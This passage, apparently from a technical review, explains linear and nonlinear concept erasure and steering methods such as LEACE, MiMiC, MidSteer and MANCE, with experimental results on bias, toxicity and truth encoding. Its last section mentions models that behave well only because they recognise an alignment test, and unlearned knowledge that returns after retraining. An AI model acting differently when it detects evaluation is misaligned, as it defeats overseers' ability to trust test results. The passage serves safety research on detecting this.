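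Spectral attribute removal (SAL), another eraser, also hides part of speech from every linear probe, but it uses an orthogonal projection and so changes the representations more. It raised LLaMA 30B's loss to 3.16, which is 1.2 bits higher than with LEACE. Both methods removed all the linear information about part of speech, so the extra loss must come from other effects of the edit. *LEACE* concludes that using SAL alone would have overestimated the importance of part of speech. LEACE may also overestimate it, but by less.

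Erasing random directions is a weak control here because a few random directions out of thousands usually carry little of the information the network uses. A stronger control would erase another property whose class means are just as far apart.

### Fairness after erasure

Fairness tests also examine whether a network uses the information it encodes, in a setting with practical consequences. They check whether a classifier treats men and women alike once it can no longer find gender in a biography. The usual measure is the gap in true positive rates, which for nurses is the difference between how often the classifier correctly identifies female nurses and how often it correctly identifies male nurses. The figures below combine the gaps for all professions.

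In the R-LACE paper, Ravfogel and colleagues tested a BERT model they had fine-tuned to predict professions. Deleting one direction reduced the accuracy of gender prediction from 96.89% to 54.59%, which is close to chance. The gap fell only from 0.123 to 0.117, a smaller change than the variation between training runs. They concluded that the connection between predicting gender and this kind of bias is "not clear cut".

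One possible reason is that earlier layers had already used gender to predict the profession, so deleting gender from the last layer would not undo that effect.

The choice of measure also matters. Linear erasure makes a linear classifier's average score for all men equal to its average for all women, whereas the true positive gap compares men and women within one profession. These can conflict. In the example with t and c, the classifier treated everyone with t = 1 alike before erasure, and erasure equalised the overall averages by giving people of the same profession different scores.

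In BERT without fine-tuning, LEACE did narrow the gap from 0.198 to 0.084 when the researchers kept the original profession classifier. After they refitted the classifier to the edited representations, its accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.1%, but the gap widened again to 0.158, so most of the improvement had depended on keeping the original classifier.

Switching to another eraser wouldn't necessarily help. Holstege and colleagues proved that if two projections delete the same directions, a linear classifier refitted without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions after either one. LEACE and mean projection delete the same direction when a concept has two values, so the result applies to them. The choice between them matters when the rest of the network stays frozen, as it does in amnesic probing.

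### How a network comes to encode truth

Researchers apply erasure to a trained network to try to work out what information it uses. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) instead built a small network in which they could trace how a concept arises and how the network uses it. Earlier studies had found that language models separate true from false statements linearly, but had not explained why.

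Their explanation begins with the training text, where false statements tend to occur near other false statements. A model that detects one can therefore better predict the next. In a collection of news articles with events labelled true or false, two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance.

The toy training data simplify this to sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, such as "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". In most sequences both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. A model that detects a false first pair can therefore be less confident about the second. With many possible attributes, this lowers the loss by up to one bit per sequence when half the sequences are true, and by about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

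The simplest version of the model has one layer, which averages information from the subject and the attribute. Each contributes the vector of its correct counterpart minus a vector for itself. These contributions cancel for France and Paris, but for France and Rome they leave terms that make the representation longer.

No linear probe can detect truth at this point, because the representation is the sum of one part that depends on the subject and another that depends on the attribute. Under any linear probe, the scores for France–Paris and Italy–Rome therefore add up to the same total as the scores for France–Rome and Italy–Paris, so no threshold can separate the two true pairs from the two false ones.

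Normalisation, a standard step that divides each representation by its length, makes the representation of truth linear. Every representation has a fixed component that marks its position in the sequence. True pairs have shorter representations, so this component is larger for them after the division. If all the contributions have weight 1, it becomes 0.71 for true pairs and 0.58 for false ones, so a probe can tell them apart from that component alone. The division also lowers the loss by making the model's predictions of the second attribute more confident after a true pair.

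The researchers then trained all the parameters of a one-layer transformer on data in which 99% of sequences were true. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, and at first it predicted the memorised attribute even after a false pair. A linear truth encoding appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and at roughly the same time the model became less confident after false pairs. Probes failed before the normalisation step and succeeded after it, as the theory predicts. Small transformers trained on simple factual sentences in English also memorised first and encoded truth later.

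This is better evidence of use than a probe or an erasure alone could give, because the researchers can trace how the model computes the signal and why the signal lowers the loss. Showing the same for a large model is harder. In Llama 3 8B, a linear classifier separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. Putting two false sentences before a factual one, instead of two true ones, also made the correct answer about 4.5 times less likely.

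To test whether the encoding affects the output, Ravfogel and colleagues subtracted the mean representation of false statements at layer 11 from the mean for true statements, then added three times the difference to every representation at that layer. This tended to make the correct answer more likely, even after false sentences, so the direction can influence the model's predictions about facts. But because the added vector was three times the natural difference, the test doesn't show how much the model relies on that direction without intervention.

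Ravfogel and colleagues describe their mechanism as one way a truth encoding can arise, and probably not the only one. "Truth" in their data means the attribute that usually accompanies a subject in training. The synthetic data contain only one kind of relation, and the false statements in them are random, whereas real falsehoods are often plausible. In training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, truth became easier to probe while the model was still memorising facts, so the two phases overlapped. They also found no sign that normalisation made truth linear in that model, where the signal built up gradually over many layers.

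## Steering, editing and what a linear edit leaves behind

Erasing a concept removes information from a model but doesn't determine how the model behaves without it. A language model that can no longer distinguish toxic from harmless text may still write toxic text, and Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Representation Surgery* that it could even write more of it. Erasure suits a classifier that should ignore gender, but a developer who wants a less toxic chatbot needs steering, which moves the representations of toxic text towards those of harmless text.

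### The smallest edit that steers

Singh and colleagues looked for the smallest edit that changes only the toxic representations and gives them the same mean as the harmless ones, so that toxicity becomes linearly guarded. They considered affine edits, which combine a linear map with a fixed shift, and measured size by mean squared distance. The best edit is just a shift by the difference between the class means:

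x → x + (mean of harmless − mean of toxic).

Matching the means fixes the average displacement of the toxic representations. The mean squared displacement equals the squared length of that average plus the variance around it, so it is smallest when every toxic representation moves by the same vector. This argument doesn't assume that the edit is affine, so a nonlinear edit can't match the means with a smaller mean squared displacement.

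This shift is the usual steering vector, which researchers had been using without a proof that it was optimal. But the proof applies only if the toxic representations move and the harmless ones don't. Researchers often add a steering vector to every representation, as in the truth-direction test on Llama 3 8B. Both class means then shift by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change and a new linear probe separates the classes as well as before.

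Selective steering needs a way to decide which representations to move. For gender, Singh and colleagues used a small neural network that was 96.8% accurate. For toxicity, they moved any representation closer to the toxic mean than to the harmless one.

Their second method, MiMiC (Minimally Modified Counterfactuals), also matches the covariances of the two classes, meaning how widely each number in a representation varies and how the numbers vary together. Suppose a representation is a single number, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for toxic text, and mean 3 and standard deviation 2 for harmless text. Mean matching moves a toxic point from 1 to 4. MiMiC moves it to 5, because a point one standard deviation above the toxic mean should end up one standard deviation above the harmless mean. If both classes are Gaussian, which real representations need not be, MiMiC makes their distributions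 identical, and then even a nonlinear classifier can't separate them.

In the fairness test on biographies, matching covariances clearly narrowed the gap in true positive rates between men and women, even with a refitted profession classifier. In BERT, the gap was 0.155 before any edit, 0.137 after LEACE, 0.141 after mean matching and 0.093 after MiMiC, which matches covariances as well as means. MiMiC lowered profession accuracy from 79.9% to 78.5%.

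In the toxicity experiment, they steered GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, at its last layer before it generated each new word. They gave it 10,000 harmless prompts and sampled 25 short continuations of each. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger model predicts the text, so lower values indicate more fluent writing.

| Method | Toxicity of the worst continuation, on average | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
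|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.39 | 25% | 24.66 |
| Mean matching | 0.33 | 16% | 28.00 |
| MiMiC | 0.29 | 9% | 30.7 |
| DExperts | 0.21 | 2% | 27.15 |

Both edits reduced toxicity but made the text less fluent. DExperts, an earlier method, reduced toxicity more and produced more fluent text than either edit, but it requires training additional models. Singh and colleagues fitted their edits to the last word of complete sentences but applied them at every step of generation, which they suggest is part of why the edits did worse.

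### Erasing and switching with one formula

A common way to suppress a concept is to subtract the part of each representation that lies along the steering vector. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is the same as erasure with LEACE if the data are already centred and whitened. Subtracting twice as much switches the concept to its opposite value.

The two-dimensional example with class means (1, 1) and (−1, −1) shows how this works. With a strength setting β, the LEACE formula becomes

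r(x) = x − β · ((4x₁ + x₂)/5) · (1, 1).

With β = 1, both means move to the origin and the concept is gone. With β = 2, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) swap places.

The switch therefore works in both directions, which is often unwanted. Gaintseva and colleagues tried to make the image generator SDXL draw motorcycles when asked for horses. The doubled LEACE edit did this, but it also turned motorcycles into horses. On motorcycle prompts, a score for how well the pictures matched "motorcycle" fell from 70.7 to 53.3.

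MidSteer instead finds the smallest affine edit that gives the representations the same covariance with the "horse" label as they originally had with the "motorcycle" label. The score on motorcycle prompts stayed at 70.7, and the edit changed horses into motorcycles about as well as before. If the target label is the same for every input, its covariance with the representations is zero and MidSteer reduces to LEACE.

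Gaintseva and colleagues also steered Llama-2-7B-chat from toxicity to helpfulness. On toxic prompts, with the strength β set to 5 for every method, MidSteer lowered the toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281, while the LEACE-based switch lowered it only to 0.346. Ordinary steering raised it to 0.380 and badly damaged the model's handling of unrelated concepts. But MidSteer left the helpfulness score unchanged at 0.117.

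### What nonlinear classifiers can still find

Nonlinear classifiers can often still recover a concept easily after linear erasure. A small one recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after INLP and over 90% after R-LACE. The higher figure is unsurprising because R-LACE deletes far fewer dimensions.

An output layer can also make a linearly guarded concept recoverable again. In the four-cluster example, a classifier with several outputs did this by picking the largest score. With two outputs, the decision depends on a single linear score. A linear layer applied to that score is still a linear function of the representation, so it can't recover the concept.

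In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried making the eraser nonlinear too. A kernel lets a linear method work with an expanded set of features, such as squares and products of the original numbers, without computing them all. They played the R-LACE game in the expanded space, then trained a network to turn the results back into ordinary word vectors.

Kernel-based erasure worked only against a classifier that used the same kernel with the same settings. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, that classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from over 99% to an average of 59%. A classifier using a polynomial kernel with different settings was 98% accurate, and a neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel was used for erasure.

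*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains the failure. Linear erasure in an expanded space stops linear classifiers in that space, but a classifier can apply another nonlinear step to the result. The paper's method, Obliviator, trains a network to reduce HSIC, a statistic that sums squared covariances between nonlinear features of the representation and features of the label. With suitable kernels, HSIC is zero only if the representation and the label are independent, so that no classifier can do better than chance. Obliviator lowers HSIC in stages and tries to preserve other information at each stage. It works from a finite sample, however, and may not reduce HSIC to zero.

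*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) starts from the idea that representations of real inputs occupy only a small, curved part of the space, and that edits do less damage if they stay within it. The method repeats these steps:

1. Train a small neural network to predict the concept.
2. For each representation, find the direction in which that prediction changes fastest.
3. Keep only the part of this direction along which nearby representations of real inputs vary.
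4. Shrink the representation's component along the result, moving it only a fraction of the distance to its neighbours.

The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and a projection that reduces differences in covariance. Avitan and colleagues tested it on 13 language models and three concepts: gender, sycophancy and the safety of a response. The table shows how much more accurately a neural network trained after erasure could predict the erased concept than always guessing the most common class. Erasure was allowed to lower accuracy on a second concept, such as profession, by at most three points. The last column counts only the cases in which a method stayed within that limit.

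| Method | Average advantage over guessing | Cases reduced to chance |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 points | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 13.8 points | 7 of 39 |
| Obliviator | 4.0 points | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ without step 3 or the local step limit | 9.8 points | 11 of 30 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 points | 32 of 37 |

The comparison with the version without the local constraints is good evidence that staying near real representations helps. The comparison with Obliviator is less clear, because Avitan and colleagues report elsewhere that Obliviator stayed within the limit in only 13 cases and left no leakage in those. The gains come from gender and safety, because Avitan and colleagues judged that linear erasers had already dealt with sycophancy, so MANCE had nothing to add there.

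MANCE does not guarantee erasure. It trains against one small neural network and the test uses another, so a different kind of classifier might recover the concept better, as in the kernel experiments. MANCE is also slower than LEACE. In a test on gender, it took about eight minutes, while LEACE took seconds.

Ravfogel's most recent work in this area combines nonlinear erasure with steering. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train one network to compress each representation into a code that is independent of the concept, and a second to rebuild the representation from the code and the concept label. The code is the erased representation, and giving the second network a different label produces a steered representation.

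They proved that if the rebuilding is perfect and the code is fully independent of the concept, the code keeps everything except the concept. The proof assumes that everything else in the representation is independent of the concept, which is false for gender and profession. Training also only approximates perfect rebuilding and full independence. Still, on BERT representations of biographies, their method kept profession accuracy at about 74% with gender accuracy near chance, compared with about 61% for the better version of Obliviator.

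The advantage over affine steering was smaller. On Qwen2.5-7B, the nonlinear method lowered toxicity from 0.163 to 0.074, and MiMiC lowered it to 0.078. Both stayed about equally close to the prompt's topic, but the nonlinear method's text was slightly more fluent (perplexity of 3.81 versus 3.94).

### Hidden overall but readable within a group

The INLP paper warned in 2020 that a concept hidden across a whole dataset might still be readable within one part of it. Erasure can even cause this. In the example with profession t and gender c, after LEACE, people with t = 1 score 0.4 if c = 1 and 1.6 if c = −1. Anyone who knows a person's profession can then read their gender from a score that originally depended only on profession.

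He and colleagues proved that linear erasure cannot avoid some leakage of this kind. If profession and gender are associated, and the edited representations still carry a linear signal about profession, that signal alone would make the average representations of men and women differ. To make the averages equal, the edit has to introduce an opposite difference between men and women within professions. In the example, the two professions are 2 apart on the edited score, and the share of people with t = 1 differs by 0.6 between the genders. The difference within each profession is therefore 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, which is the gap between 0.4 and 1.6.

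SPLICE, which later papers call SPLINCE, preserves the covariance with the task label but has the same problem. In the example, it changes the two scores for t = 1 from 0.4 and 1.6 to 0.625 and 2.5, which reveal gender just as well. SPLICE is useful when the rest of a model stays frozen and depends on the task signal keeping its original strength. Even then, Holstege and colleagues report that it sometimes fails in middle layers, where preserving the task signal can distort the representations too much.

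Nonlinear erasure has the same problem. Suppose profession and gender are independent binary variables, each evenly split between its two values, and an edited representation records only whether they match. The representation is independent of gender, but anyone who knows the profession can infer gender from it.

He and colleagues measured the effect on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the concept to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube. They used AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. After LEACE, a linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser. But among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker still scored 0.771, compared with 0.870 before erasure. This leak is easy to miss in the overall results, where an attacker stronger than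 the linear probe scored 0.804 on new data, because the diagnosis alone would give 0.886.

LEACE also lowered the linear score for detecting a collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore proposed TC-LEACE, which equalises the class means within each task group but lets them differ overall. In the profession example, it leaves t unchanged and replaces c with 0.6t, so the representation reveals gender only as far as profession does. On the X-rays, it raised the detection score to 0.865 but left within-diagnosis leakage almost unchanged at 0.767, so it reduced the damage to the task without improving protection. On 85 pairs of attributes in face photographs, most only weakly associated, its average benefit was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

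### Linear edits in safety work

These limits matter when a developer uses a linear edit as evidence that a model is safe. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) remove the directions of unwanted concepts from a model's representations during fine-tuning, so that training doesn't build on them. While the projection is active, it passes nothing along those directions to later layers, so training can't reinforce their use at that point. But training can still use correlated directions or a nonlinear version of the concept, and later layers can rebuild what an earlier projection removed. Only testing how the finished model behaves can show whether it learned what the edit was meant to prevent.

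Developers report a related use in recent system cards, the safety reports published with new models. A model might behave well only because it recognises an alignment test, so they suppress its internal representations of being evaluated and run the test again. If it then behaves worse, the edited directions affect its behaviour, but the cause could be a correlated feature or general damage. Edits of the same size along unrelated directions help to rule out general damage. If its behaviour stays the same, the model may still be recognising the test through information that the edit missed. Unchanged behaviour is especially weak evidence that recognition doesn't matter when the edit subtracts one fixed vector from every representation, because this leaves test and non-test inputs as linearly separable at that layer as before.

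Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a model, such as facts about a dangerous subject. A model that stops answering questions about that subject may have lost the knowledge or only stopped expressing it. The ConceptVectors benchmark tests which has happened by examining the parameters that store a concept as well as the model's answers.

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) give an example of the difference in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*. Two existing unlearning methods, ELM and RMU, reduced Gemma-2-2b-it's accuracy on questions about the target concepts to 15% and 21.8% of its original level. In a relearning test, further training brought accuracy back to 85.4% and 79.4%. Their method, PISCES, uses a sparse autoencoder to break up the parameter vectors that contribute to a layer's output, suppresses the parts linked to the concept, and writes the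 edited vectors back into the model. They report that it is up to 38% more robust to relearning than earlier methods.

Erasing a concept from a model's representations doesn't prove that the model has lost its knowledge of that concept. The eraser equalises class means at one layer on the data used to fit it, but the parameters that produced the information stay unchanged. Someone with access to the model can remove the edit. Developers can merge an affine edit into a layer's weights, as Gaintseva and colleagues note, which makes it harder to remove. But the merged edit performs the same calculation, so any nonlinear information that survived the original edit remains.
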